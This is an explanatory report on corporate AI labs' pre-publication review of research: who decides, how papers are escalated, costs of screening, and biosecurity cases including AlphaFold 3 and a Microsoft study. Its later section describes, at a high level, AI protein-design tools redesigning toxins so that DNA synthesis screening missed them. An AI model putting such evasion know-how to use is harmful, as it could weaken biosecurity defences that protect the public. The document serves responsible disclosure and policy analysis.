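# Who decides, who escalates and who can appeal when an AI lab reviews a paper before publication

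## What publication review in an AI lab is and who takes part

Publication review is a company's internal check of a paper, blog post, dataset or piece of code before its researchers release it outside the company. Google, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI employ scientists who publish in journals and at conferences much as university scientists do, but their employers can stop them from publishing. *Rules for Corporate AI Researchers*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes company control over papers, including the right to block one when that suits the company, as "the de facto policy in many companies today".

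In peer review, which comes later, outside scientists advise a journal or conference on whether the work is sound. Academics also use "pre-publication review" in a narrower sense. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, asked for views on a strong norm or policy of serious, informed discussion about the ethics of publishing a result. Company reviewers may well have that discussion, but they also look for trade secrets, legal exposure and sentences that would look bad if quoted in a newspaper.

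### From draft to release

The best-documented procedure is Google's as it stood in late 2020, because a dispute over one paper led to the publication of two internal emails. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, had co-written the paper, which was about the risks of large language models, the systems that generate text. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed her email to coworkers and an email that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, sent to staff after she left. (Google said she had resigned; Gebru said Google had fired her.) VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020) followed one Google paper through review by colleagues, a subject expert and the manager, and through an approval system called PubApprove. Together, these accounts give a fair picture of the usual process.

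Review starts with the author, who makes sure that the paper is correct, credits the right people and meets the conference deadline. Authors often show a draft to colleagues first. Gebru wrote that she had sent hers to more than 30 researchers, and had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before she began writing it.

The author then asks for approval. Dean's email said that every paper shared outside Google must go through review, and that reviewers want two weeks for it. The manager or research lead has a say at this point and protects the team's standards, reputation and other projects.

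Subject reviewers know the paper's field. They check its accuracy and, in areas such as biology or computer security, look for content that a layperson would miss. How closely Google's reviewers check quality is disputed. Dean said Gebru's paper was refused because it "ignored too much relevant research". Nicolas Le Roux, a Google scientist quoted in Information Age's *Google sacks AI expert over research paper*, said reviewers had always checked his own submissions for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review". Both accounts could be true if routine papers got a light check and Gebru's got a heavier one, but then an author could hardly have known in advance which to expect.

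Lawyers protect trade secrets and try to keep the company from putting in writing anything a plaintiff or regulator could use against it. Policy staff protect its relations with governments, and communications staff protect its public image. In December 2020, Dave and Dastin of Reuters reported that Google had added a "sensitive topics" review that year, on top of its standard check for problems such as disclosure of trade secrets. The new review required researchers to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on any of dozens of subjects, including face analysis, the oil industry, China, religion, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services.

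Some papers also go to a responsibility council, an internal group meant to protect people outside the company and hold the company to its stated principles. DeepMind (2022) described one that met every two weeks to evaluate "projects, papers, and collaborations". Experts from many disciplines rotated through it. At Google DeepMind, the Responsibility and Safety Council now does this work. Such groups include a wider range of professions than a research department does. Google's early responsible innovation team, for example, included social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists, privacy advisers and lawyers, according to 9to5Google.

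Executives are the last to take part, and they protect the company as a whole. In Gebru's case, Dean wrote that he and Megan Kacholia, another research executive, "ultimately made" the decision. Executives can also rule on a whole line of research. According to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), a council of senior Google executives considered large language models in 2021 and determined that research on them could continue "cautiously".

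If nobody objects, the author submits the paper for peer review. Only the author and perhaps the manager benefit professionally when a paper comes out, while the others involved are mainly accountable for any problems it causes.

### Why a reviewer flags a paper

A paper is flagged when someone in the review marks it as needing more than routine approval. There are three grounds for holding a paper back, and more than one can apply.

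A hazard ground applies when a paper's content could help someone cause serious harm. A clear example would be a paper that printed the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.

Reviewers may object to a paper on commercial grounds if it would help competitors or reveal trade secrets. Long before the current AI boom, Google wrote a paper on MapReduce, a method for spreading a large computation across many machines. Some people inside the company worried that publishing it would benefit Google's rivals, according to the blogger ezyang (2012).

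A reputational objection is that the paper would embarrass the company or create legal or political trouble for it. One of Dave and Dastin's sources described a paper on understanding foreign languages whose authors softened a reference to Google Translate's mistakes at the request of company reviewers.

Arguments about hazard often use the term "information hazard", which Bostrom (2011) defined in *Information Hazards* as a risk from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information can be specific data, such as a weapon blueprint, or a general idea, such as using a fission reaction to make a bomb.

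Research is dual-use when the same result can be used for good or for harm. The World Health Organization describes dual-use research in the life sciences as research "intended for benefit, but which might easily be misapplied to do harm". Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed adapting this wording for AI.

Neither term is enough to decide what to do with a paper. The Montreal institute held that AI as a whole "squarely falls" into the dual-use category, so the label does little to distinguish one AI paper from another. The institute suggested scaling the requirements for publication to the risk that reviewers see in each paper. Bostrom's catalogue of information hazards includes competitiveness, intellectual property and embarrassment hazards, so in his vocabulary the term can cover an unflattering test score as well as a pathogen's genome.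 A reviewer who writes only "information hazard" on a paper has not told the author whether the danger is to the public or to the company.

### What can happen to a flagged paper

Six outcomes are possible, and most of them have a recorded case.

- Release as written. This is the ordinary result; Dean wrote that Google had approved dozens of earlier papers by Gebru or her Google co-authors.
- Release after changes. A senior Google manager told the authors of a study of recommendation systems, the software that picks what users see next, to "take great care to strike a positive tone". Dave and Dastin saw a draft with "concerns" about disinformation and political polarization. The published version instead credited such systems with the potential to promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content".
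- Removal of a part. Another Google paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. After company reviews the authors took out a discussion of how this might break copyright or European privacy law, and Google published the rest. Researchers and reviewers had exchanged more than 100 emails.
- Delay. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report of a six-month embargo on certain papers.
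- Limited sharing. The lab gives the full work to chosen outsiders and the public gets less, or nothing. OpenAI did this in 2019 with the larger versions of GPT-2, a text-generating model.
- Refusal. Gebru wrote that her manager's manager told her "it has been decided" that she must retract the paper, which the authors had by then submitted to a conference.

When a lab withholds a paper because its findings could be dangerous, it may only delay them by a few months or years. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research*, a summary of a discussion hosted by Partnership on AI, a coalition of labs, academics and charities, pointed out that other labs may be close to the same result. The useful question is then what anyone does with the extra time. The argument applies poorly to papers withheld for reputational reasons, because a rival lab has no particular reason to rediscover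 an embarrassing fact about another company's product.

### From open publication to controls

Before 2019, openness was the default in AI research, but few labs always released runnable systems or enough detail for others to replicate a result easily, as *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) observed. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) put pre-publication risk assessment on the research agenda, along with sharing some results only among people and organisations that met set criteria. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that year that it expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It acted on that expectation in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It published a technical paper but held back the training code, the dataset and the full model of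 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), for fear that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, called the decision "unusual" in a community that normally shared its models. OpenAI then adopted what it called staged release, which gave people time to study each version before it released a larger one. It released a small model in February, one of 345 million parameters in May and one of 774 million in August. By August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It released the full model in November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" in *GPT-2 1.5B release*, which is equally consistent with the delay having helped and with the danger having been exaggerated.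 Google introduced its sensitive-topics review in 2020, and stricter controls followed in 2025 and 2026. Those at Google DeepMind served to protect the company's competitive edge, according to current and former scientists cited in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

### What the labs have made public

Google has published more about its review process than most labs, but still very little. *The AI Principles Review Process*, a one-page Google outline marked "Proprietary + Confidential", lists four steps: intake, analysis, decision and adjustment. Reviewers consider "an ongoing pipeline of new AI research papers" along with product ideas, consult internal experts and apply precedents. But the outline describes the decision step in terms of products. Reviewers decide whether to pursue an "AI application", and a council of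 senior executives takes over if several products might be affected. The outline gives no time limit for reviewing a paper and no way for an author to appeal a refusal.

After Gebru left, Google wrote in its 2021 update that it had "updated our research review process to increase consistency and transparency". The same sentence then turns to human resources specialists and staff retention. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) is more specific about launches and names a Google DeepMind forum that approves model releases. Its passage on governance forums covers models and applications but does not mention research papers.

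Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* names the co-chairs of the lab's council and the standard they apply, Google's AI Principles, but gives no steps or deadlines for a paper. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (2024) explains the lab's thinking about hazard for one release, including why, after consulting a broad range of experts, the lab expected its protein-structure model to help with problems such as pandemic preparedness. The document gives reasons for that decision only, so an author with a different paper could not work out from it who would decide or when.

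Similarly, OpenAI published an unusually full list of what it weighed before releasing the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, including how easily people could use it to generate coherent text, how soon others might replicate it, what evidence of use it had seen and how much demand there was for beneficial purposes. OpenAI named the post's authors and the people who commented on drafts, but did not identify who had the power to approve the release.

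Most of the remaining evidence comes from journalists and departing staff. Dave and Dastin drew on internal web pages, correspondence and interviews with employees, which makes their account of Google in 2020 fairly strong. Reports on later years rely more on unnamed sources. Partnership on AI has also published a white paper with recommendations for researchers and research leaders, but proposals like this don't show what any lab does.

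Research organisations ordinarily post written review procedures. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in the US keeps its publication review policy on an open web page. Berkeley Lab's *Patents* (2024) covers journal papers, conference talks, abstracts and doctoral theses, applies to all employees and affiliates, including part-timers, and names two patent lawyers to contact. The policy deals with patents, which are easier to write rules for than pathogens or bad press. Even so, Berkeley researchers can look up whom to ask before submitting a paper, and outsiders can check this too.

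## Sorting papers and deciding which ones go to senior reviewers

A large lab cannot read every paper closely, so it starts with triage, in which someone clears most papers immediately and picks out the few that need closer review. An escalation threshold is the written condition under which a paper must go to someone more senior or more expert for a decision. Because the condition is written down, authors can guess what will happen to a draft before they submit it, and an auditor can check afterwards whether the reviewers followed their own rule.

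The public documents from Google, Google DeepMind and OpenAI described above contain no such threshold for papers. The nearest evidence is a news report on a topic list that Google used in 2020, Microsoft's own figures for a product review programme, and a set of recommendations from Partnership on AI. The four steps below are a proposal that borrows from all of these and do not describe any one lab.

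### From questionnaire to council

The author fills in a short questionnaire when asking for approval. The questions should be about facts rather than opinions, so that someone else can check the answers. For example, "Does the code include a working attack on software now in use?" is better than "Could this research be dangerous?", to which authors will tend to answer no. Other questions might cover whether the paper gives laboratory steps for altering an organism, or who outside the company has already seen a draft.

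Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) described a system for product releases in which employees answer "a small set of fact-based questions" and then automatically get the requirements that match the release's level of risk. Teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases between July 2025 and June 2026, and Microsoft added quality checks on the sorting.

A first reader from outside the author's team compares the questionnaire answers with the draft. Half an hour is enough for most papers. The first reader can clear a paper, put a question to the author or pass it to a senior reviewer, but should not be able to refuse it, because a generalist working at that speed will often be wrong. The reader should also be free to flag a paper whose questionnaire answers raise no concerns. Partnership on AI's white paper *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) cautions against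 judging a paper solely by the risks its author has listed.

A specialist, who may have to come from outside the lab, reads the flagged papers in full, including the code and appendices. The specialist works out what someone could do with the paper that they could not do before, and whether cutting a passage would solve the problem. Partnership on AI recommended a similar stage for conferences and journals, in which a separate, multidisciplinary group would assess papers that pose a significant risk and look for a way to publish them, such as redaction, staged release or giving the code only to vetted people. It argued that judging a paper's consequences takes different expertise from judging its scientific merit, which is also true inside a lab.

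The council or executive sees only the papers that the specialist cannot settle with the author. Each paper should come with the specialist's written judgement, the author's reply and the reason it was flagged. Otherwise the senior reviewers must either repeat the specialist's reading or decide from the title and abstract.

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) sets out a similar escalation process for biologists who apply for US federal money. It covers experiments that could make a biological agent more dangerous. The lead scientist attests in writing whether a proposal might fall under the policy. If it might, the scientist analyses the risks and benefits with a review group at the same institution. The group must have at least five qualified members and no conflicts of interest. The funding agency checks the attestations,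 and a single independent body reviews the risky proposals that the agency is considering and makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable. The process is not yet fully in operation. An earlier policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, but a White House order the day before called for it to be revised or replaced within 120 days. The replacement came on 20 July 2026 and gave agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue guidance. Federal funding for potentially dangerous experiments remains suspended until the agencies issue that guidance and the review bodies exist. The policy's prohibition mostly doesn't apply to purely computational work. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*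 (2026) noted that the policy creates an interagency group to monitor AI in biology but doesn't ban the use of AI in hazardous projects.

### Topic, severity or disagreement

The easiest threshold to write is a topic list, which sends any paper on a listed subject to senior reviewers. The main source on Google's list is the Reuters report by Dave and Dastin described earlier, *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). Three current employees told them that the policy began in June 2020. Besides the subjects already mentioned, the list included sentiment analysis, COVID-19, Iran, Israel, insurance, location data, home security and telecoms. Google explained on an internal page that "seemingly inoffensive projects raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues".

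The subjects that Reuters named don't include weapons or hacking. Unless the rest of the list covered them, a paper on automating cyberattacks would have avoided the extra scrutiny given to a harmless study of self-driving cars. The list seems designed to spot reputational and legal trouble, and it may have worked well for that. It also put most of the burden on researchers who specialize in sensitive subjects, since nearly everything they write is about a subject on the list. Four staff researchers, including Margaret Mitchell, who led the ethics team with Timnit Gebru, told Reuters they believed Google was starting to interfere with crucial studies of technology's harms. Reuters could not determine whether Gebru's own disputed paper went through this review.

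Topic lists also go out of date. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) reports that the 2026 US policy replaced frameworks built around a limited list of regulated pathogens with an approach based on the potential consequences of the research. Research on an organism that nobody has thought to list can be dangerous without triggering a list-based review.

A severity threshold sends a paper up when the harm it could enable is bad enough, whatever its subject. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses programme works like this for products. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* entry explains that teams must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI of such uses. There are three triggers, and a system needs to meet only one. Its foreseeable use or misuse could:

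- have a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as when software decides who gets healthcare first;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury;
- restrict or undermine people's human rights.

Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a team of reviewers whose backgrounds include engineering, cybersecurity, social science and law. A panel of staff from across the company adds expertise in subjects such as human rights and privacy. By the 2026 report, the team had processed more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, including over 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30% of those recent cases involved AI agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers.

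The programme reviews products, not papers, although some research tools go through it. Microsoft gave the example of MatterGen, an AI tool for discovering new materials, and said that reviewers usually work out in detail who might misuse such tools and how. The case counts measure the programme's workload, but not how many risky systems it missed. Dividing 450 by 2,500 does not give an escalation rate, because Sensitive Uses also reviews systems that are not generative AI.

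Severity thresholds tend to fail because they are vague. The 2026 biology policy lists seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, and applies only where the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Two careful reviewers could read "significant" very differently. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording could complicate the rules.

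A lab can replace the adjective with a measurement, for example by escalating any paper whose method raises a model's score on a test of hazardous biology knowledge by more than ten points. This rule is easier to audit, but it works only for papers that come with a model to test, and only for dangers that the test covers. It also misses small improvements, which Partnership on AI pointed out could push a technology already known for harmful applications past a tipping point into widespread use. The group's white paper suggested sorting AI research into risk levels, as biologists do with their laboratories. It listed factors that might raise a paper's level, such as making an activity vastly more scalable or enabling the impersonation of humans. These factors can help a reader assess a paper, but most would need to be defined much more precisely to serve as thresholds.

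The remaining option is to escalate when reviewers disagree. This needs no list and no definition of severity, and it sends senior people the cases where their judgement might add something. It fails when the reviewers make the same mistake. Two machine-learning researchers may both approve a paper whose danger only a virologist would notice, and a junior reviewer who has seen a senior colleague's verdict may simply repeat it. Reviewers should therefore record their views before they discuss the paper. Partnership on AI acknowledged that judgements about research risks are subjective but gave no figures for how often reviewers differ, so a lab adopting this rule would have to find out how many papers it escalates.

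These thresholds suit different steps. A topic list is good enough for choosing questionnaire questions, because a false alarm wastes only half an hour. The specialist needs a severity standard, and it is sensible to involve the council when the specialist and another reader disagree.

### What a screen catches and what it costs

In an illustrative example, a lab produces 500 papers a year, of which 10 are hazardous. (Google is larger; Jeff Dean spoke in 2020 of more than 1,000 research projects in a year.) The first reader catches 90% of the hazardous papers and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The reader therefore flags 58 papers, 9 hazardous and 49 harmless. The 442 papers the reader clears include one hazardous paper.

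If 10 of 500 papers are hazardous and the screen is right 90% of the time for both hazardous and harmless papers, it flags 9 hazardous papers and 49 harmless ones. About five in six flagged papers are harmless because hazardous papers are rare. An executive who blocked every flagged paper would block 49 harmless papers to stop 9 hazardous ones. In general, if a share *p* of all papers is hazardous, and the screen catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the hazardous share of flagged papers is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Here that is 0.018 / 0.116, or about 16%. If only 2 of the 500 papers were hazardous, it would be about 1 in 29. Outsiders do not know the true share of hazardous papers at any lab, and the labs may not know it either.

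Suppose specialists read all 58 flagged papers, and they too catch 90% of the hazardous ones and wrongly keep 10% of the others. They pass on about 8 hazardous papers and 5 harmless ones, so the council gets 13 papers instead of 58, and most of them are hazardous. But the specialists also clear about one hazardous paper, so nearly two of the ten get through review each year instead of one. Adding a second screen in series reduces false alarms but lets more hazardous papers through, which is easy to forget when "another layer of review" sounds safer.

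If the first reader spends half an hour on each paper, a specialist six hours, and five council members two hours each, the year's reviews would take 250 + 348 + 130 = 728 hours, less than half of one full-time job. Without the specialists, the council would need 580 hours instead of 130, and senior executives' time is harder to get.

The lab can move the first reader's threshold up or down:

| First reader's threshold | Hazardous papers caught | Harmless papers flagged | Hazardous papers missed | Specialist hours |
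|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (catches 70%, flags 3% of the rest) | 7 | 15 | 3 | 130 |
| Middle (catches 90%, flags 10% of the rest) | 9 | 49 | 1 | 348 |
| Low (catches 99%, flags 30% of the rest) | 9.9 | 147 | 0.1 | 941 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle takes about 109 specialist hours for each extra hazardous paper caught. Lowering it from middle to low takes about 660. Spending 660 hours is well worth it to catch a paper that would help someone start an epidemic, but unreasonable for one that would only bring a week of bad press. This is a good reason to set different thresholds for different kinds of objection.

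The low threshold can even result in the council receiving fewer hazardous papers than under the middle threshold, because specialists who have to read nearly three times as many papers will probably read them less well. If their catch rate falls from 90% to 80%, the council receives 7.9 hazardous papers a year, compared with 8.1 under the middle threshold.

A disagreement rule has different drawbacks. Under this rule, two first readers read every paper independently, and a paper goes to senior reviewers if either objects. If each reader were as accurate as the one above, both would miss a given hazardous paper only 1% of the time. But they would send up 103 papers a year, including 88 harmless ones on which they had split. The 1% figure holds only if the readers make unrelated mistakes. If they have the same training and the same blind spots, the second reader could add 250 hours of work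 and catch nothing the first missed.

Papers arrive in bunches, a problem that authors will notice most and that annual totals don't show. If 200 of the 500 come in just before a big conference deadline, the first reader flags about 23 of them, and those need roughly 139 specialist hours. Two specialists who can each spare ten hours a week would take seven weeks. Google's reviewers wanted two weeks in 2020, and the lab would need 70 specialist hours a week to meet that limit.

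The lab must also decide what happens when a review passes its deadline. Automatic release is reasonable for a paper flagged over its tone, but reckless for one flagged over a pathogen. Holding every late paper lets any reviewer block publication by being slow to answer.

### Late flags and careful wording

The later a flag comes, the more harm the delay does. Google's sensitive-topics rule called for early consultation, but Reuters found that a manager reviewing the study of recommendation systems shortly before publication asked for a positive tone. The manager added, "This doesn't mean we should hide from the real challenges", but the authors had little time left to work out how to follow both parts of the request. Late objections to tone waste authors' time and damage goodwill. If the flag concerns a hazard, it may come too late to achieve anything, because the draft has already gone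 to colleagues, outside co-authors and perhaps a conference's reviewers.

Partnership on AI recommended that research leaders consider possible consequences at several points, starting when a team forms its ideas. It also recommended a more thorough review for high-stakes work and major advances. Early on, a team can still change the project, but nobody knows the results yet, and the dangerous part of a paper may be a surprise. The US biology policy addresses this by requiring scientists to evaluate their work continuously. If an experiment may have become one of the prohibited kind, they must stop at once and notify their institution and the funder within 24 hours.

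A lab could do something similar by giving its questionnaire at the start of a project, then asking only what has changed after any unexpected result and at the draft stage. A reviewer who flags a paper late should have to say what is new since it was last cleared. New evidence of danger should always count, but an objection that was already rejected shouldn't be considered again just because a different reviewer is on duty.

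Authors also learn what triggers a review, and some will word their papers to avoid it. Partnership on AI foresaw that authors might mask serious risks for fear of rejection, or play down a paper's contribution because bigger contributions bring closer scrutiny. Topic lists are the easiest triggers to evade, since changing the vocabulary may be enough. A draft of the recommendation study mentioned YouTube, but a researcher later told reviewers that the authors had "updated to remove all references to Google products". They made the change in response to a reviewer, not to avoid review. Even so, a keyword search for Google's products would no longer find the paper, though it still dealt with the kind of software YouTube uses.

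Questions about methods and results are harder to dodge than questions about subject matter, especially if the first reader opens the appendices and the code. Random checks also help. Under the US policy, the independent body may audit up to 25% of the attestations each year in which scientists declared that their work was not of the dangerous kind. In the illustrative lab, specialists would need about 660 hours to reread a quarter of the 442 cleared papers and would have a one-in-four chance of finding the single hazardous one, which is a very inefficient way to catch papers. A smaller sample is still worth rereading, because without one the lab can't estimate how many hazardous papers it misses, and authors know that nobody rereads a paper with a clean questionnaire.

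Incentives probably matter more than checks, because answering honestly may delay an author by weeks, while leaving out an awkward fact usually has no consequences. US biologists who fail to recognise and report unexpectedly dangerous work can lose their grant and become ineligible for federal life-sciences funds for up to five years. Partnership on AI urged research leaders to commend people who point out the downsides of their own work. A company could offer a more practical reward by moving papers that authors flag themselves to the front of the specialists' queue.

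Labs should also limit who can read the completed questionnaires. A frank account of how someone might misuse a result can serve as what Partnership on AI called a "roadmap" for people who intend harm.

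## Finding reviewers who understand biological and cyber risk

A machine-learning researcher can tell whether a new model predicts the shapes of proteins better than the last one, but judging whether the improvement would help someone make a weapon mostly requires knowledge of laboratory work. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it at the bench and seldom write it down. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that experts find it hard to measure how much AI adds to anyone's biological capability, partly because so much skill is tacit and partly because biological data are uncertain. A reviewer with no bench experience may be alarmed by a procedure that would fail in any real laboratory, or may approve a paper that removes the one obstacle that had been stopping people.

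Reviewers also have to know what is already public. A participant in the workshop behind the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) gave the example of an old study that shows how to get from A to B and a new one that shows how to get from B to C. The new paper may look harmless to a reviewer who hasn't read the old one. Expertise in biology doesn't guarantee adequate review either. Another participant thought oversight had been insufficient when *Cell*, a leading biology journal, published research on how a bat coronavirus could infect human cells.

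AI researchers are more familiar with computer security than with biology, which probably makes them more likely to overrate their own judgement of it. They can often read the code of an attack, but may not know how many hospitals run the vulnerable software or how long an update would take to reach them. In cryptography, it takes a specialist to tell a result that weakens a mathematical assumption from one that lets somebody read encrypted messages.

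### Where labs can find expertise

The entries below are rough judgements about a typical case, not measurements.

| Source | Speed | Cost | Confidentiality | Conflict of interest | Risk of spreading the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house specialists | Days | Full salaries, even in quiet months | Strong | The lab controls their careers | Lowest |
| Paid consultants | Weeks for the first contract, then days | Hourly fees | Depends on the contract | They want the lab to hire them again | Low if the lab uses few |
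| Academics | Weeks | Often little or nothing | Weaker, since their profession rewards openness | They may compete with the authors or want the lab's funding | Moderate |
| Government institutes and cleared staff | Weeks to months | Mostly the lab's own time | Strong towards the public, but the lab can't control official use | The state may want to exploit a finding or suppress it | Low for the public, higher for state programmes |
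| Shared industry or expert bodies | Slow until members agree on rules, then days or weeks | Membership fees and staff time | Depends on the agreement between members | Members may be rivals, or share an interest in light regulation | Grows with the membership |

No lab can employ a specialist in every field, so in-house staff will often be most useful for knowing which outside experts to consult. Staff with government clearance to read classified information can compare a paper with what hostile groups are known to be attempting. But they may be unable to explain their objection, in which case the author is refused without being told why.

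The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It's an obvious place for labs to discuss hazards, and Google DeepMind mentioned contributing to its work on biosecurity. But sending the Forum an unpublished paper would show rivals the result. A lab could avoid this by asking the Forum for a general standard, such as which kinds of biological data deserve protection, and having someone else apply it to the paper.

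Each reviewer a lab consults is also one more person who knows about the hazard. Suppose each person who reads a paper independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, whether through malice, a stolen laptop or a careless conversation. The chance of at least one leak is about 2% with two readers and about 39% with 50. A lab can safely ask 50 people a general question about protein models, but it shouldn't send that many people detailed instructions for doing something dangerous.

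Finding the right outside reviewers and signing contracts with them before a conference deadline is harder than paying them. In the illustrative lab described earlier, 13 papers a year reach the council. If two outside reviewers each spent six hours on every paper, the reviews would take 156 hours a year and cost about $47,000 at an assumed $300 an hour.

### What Google DeepMind asked before releasing AlphaFold 3

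AlphaFold 3, announced in May 2024, predicts the structures and interactions of proteins, DNA and other molecules. Google DeepMind began looking at AlphaFold's effects on biosecurity in 2020, and during the project it consulted more than 50 outside experts in fields ranging from DNA synthesis to virology and national security. John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold work, also put the number at more than 50, but Fortune (2024) listed their fields as biosecurity, bioethics and AI safety.

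The lab asked them for their views on the potential benefits and risks. Its Responsible Development and Innovation team then worked with the AlphaFold researchers and outside experts on a written assessment of how likely each risk and benefit was and how large it might be. The lab's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the assessment and gave further feedback on the release.

The assessment compared AlphaFold 3 with resources that were already available. These included other AI tools for biology and the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held around 200,000 experimentally determined structures, including proteins from viruses and other pathogens. Google DeepMind concluded that its model did not materially increase risk compared with other readily available, state-of-the-art structure prediction tools.

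Asking what a release adds is the right approach, but the answer depends heavily on the baseline. The tools already available presumably included Google DeepMind's own AlphaFold 2. A lab that compares each model only with the previous one could approve a long series of small steps without ever considering what they add up to. Participants in the National Academies workshop had the same worry about computational biology in general, and one compared it to a frog in a slowly heating kettle.

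Google DeepMind also reasoned that AlphaFold was not a tool for designing new proteins. At the workshop a year later, a participant pointed out that people were designing new proteins by using structure-prediction tools in reverse, and gave this as an example of a use that a tool's designers might not foresee. This doesn't show that the release was a mistake, but a reviewer should consider how users could adapt a tool as well as what its makers built it for.

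The visible change was that Google DeepMind blocked a few viral protein sequences on AlphaFold Server, the free website through which scientists use the model. It presented this as an experiment to prepare for more powerful models, not as a response to a danger the experts had found. It did not publish what the experts advised, whether any of them objected, what the Council's feedback changed or who made the final decision. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the consultation mattered.

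*Nature* added to the confusion by publishing the AlphaFold 3 paper without its code. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion piece from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, noted that the journal's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, appeared to give biosecurity and ethical concerns as the reason, but the lab had never explicitly said so.

Google DeepMind has since built more standing relationships. In July 2026, it and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published a joint approach to biological threats (Google DeepMind, 2026). The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats* reported that the lab had formed more than 15 partnerships with governments, scientists and biosecurity groups. These partnerships should make it quicker to find a reviewer, though they are not a paper-review panel.

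### The Microsoft study and its locked data

In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He asked Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist with a background in biological engineering, whether freely available AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that DNA manufacturers would no longer recognise them. These companies make DNA to order and screen orders for known dangers. Microsoft's own specialists needed the manufacturers' help to answer the question. Two manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, tested thousands of redesigned sequences, and their screening software missed them.

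Horvitz, Wittmann and two co-authors said in a Microsoft Research podcast that they quietly showed the work to a few trusted contacts, some of them in government. A biosecurity lead at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy called it the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, a security term for a flaw that defenders don't yet know about. The team then brought together people who understood the threat and people who ran the defences.

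Wittmann recalled that the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two. Wider tests and better fixes took longer to develop, and in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz described 10 months of confidential work. Around July 2024, the team told the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of more than 40 companies and organisations, about the flaw and the fix together. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published the study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, in *Science* in October 2025. They reported that the fixes had greatly improved detection of the redesigned proteins most likely to work.

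According to Wittmann, the authors spent between a year and a half and nearly two years working out what to put in the paper and how to release it. They consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some advised publishing in full so that people could reproduce the work and build better defences, while others advised the authors to hold back.

James Diggans of Twist, a co-author, told the National Academies workshop that reviewers' opinions reflected their own tolerance for risk. He said the most cautious reviewers could have outsized influence because authors kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. The team released a preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, in December 2024. Peer reviewers at *Science* then asked for some of the sensitive details it had withheld.

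The authors' solution was managed access, which lets outsiders apply to see material withheld from the public. They took the proposal to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Tessa Alexanian, its technical lead and another co-author, explained that the group had asked whether publishing each piece of information would change the risk at all. As a result, a lot of material went back into the paper. The authors sorted the rest into three tiers by how much it might help someone who intended harm.

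The authors chose what to withhold, and the editors of *Science* accepted the arrangement. Horvitz and his colleagues did not describe any separate approval inside Microsoft. Horvitz co-led the project and was one of the company's most senior scientists, so the case is limited evidence of how a junior author with the same paper would fare.

IBBIS now handles the requests. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each application. Successful applicants sign a usage agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. Rejected applicants are told why and can dispute the reasons. That is more than Google offers an author in the public outline of its review process. Under the rules, IBBIS can also declassify material when the risk subsides, and hand the job to another trusted organisation if it can no longer do it.

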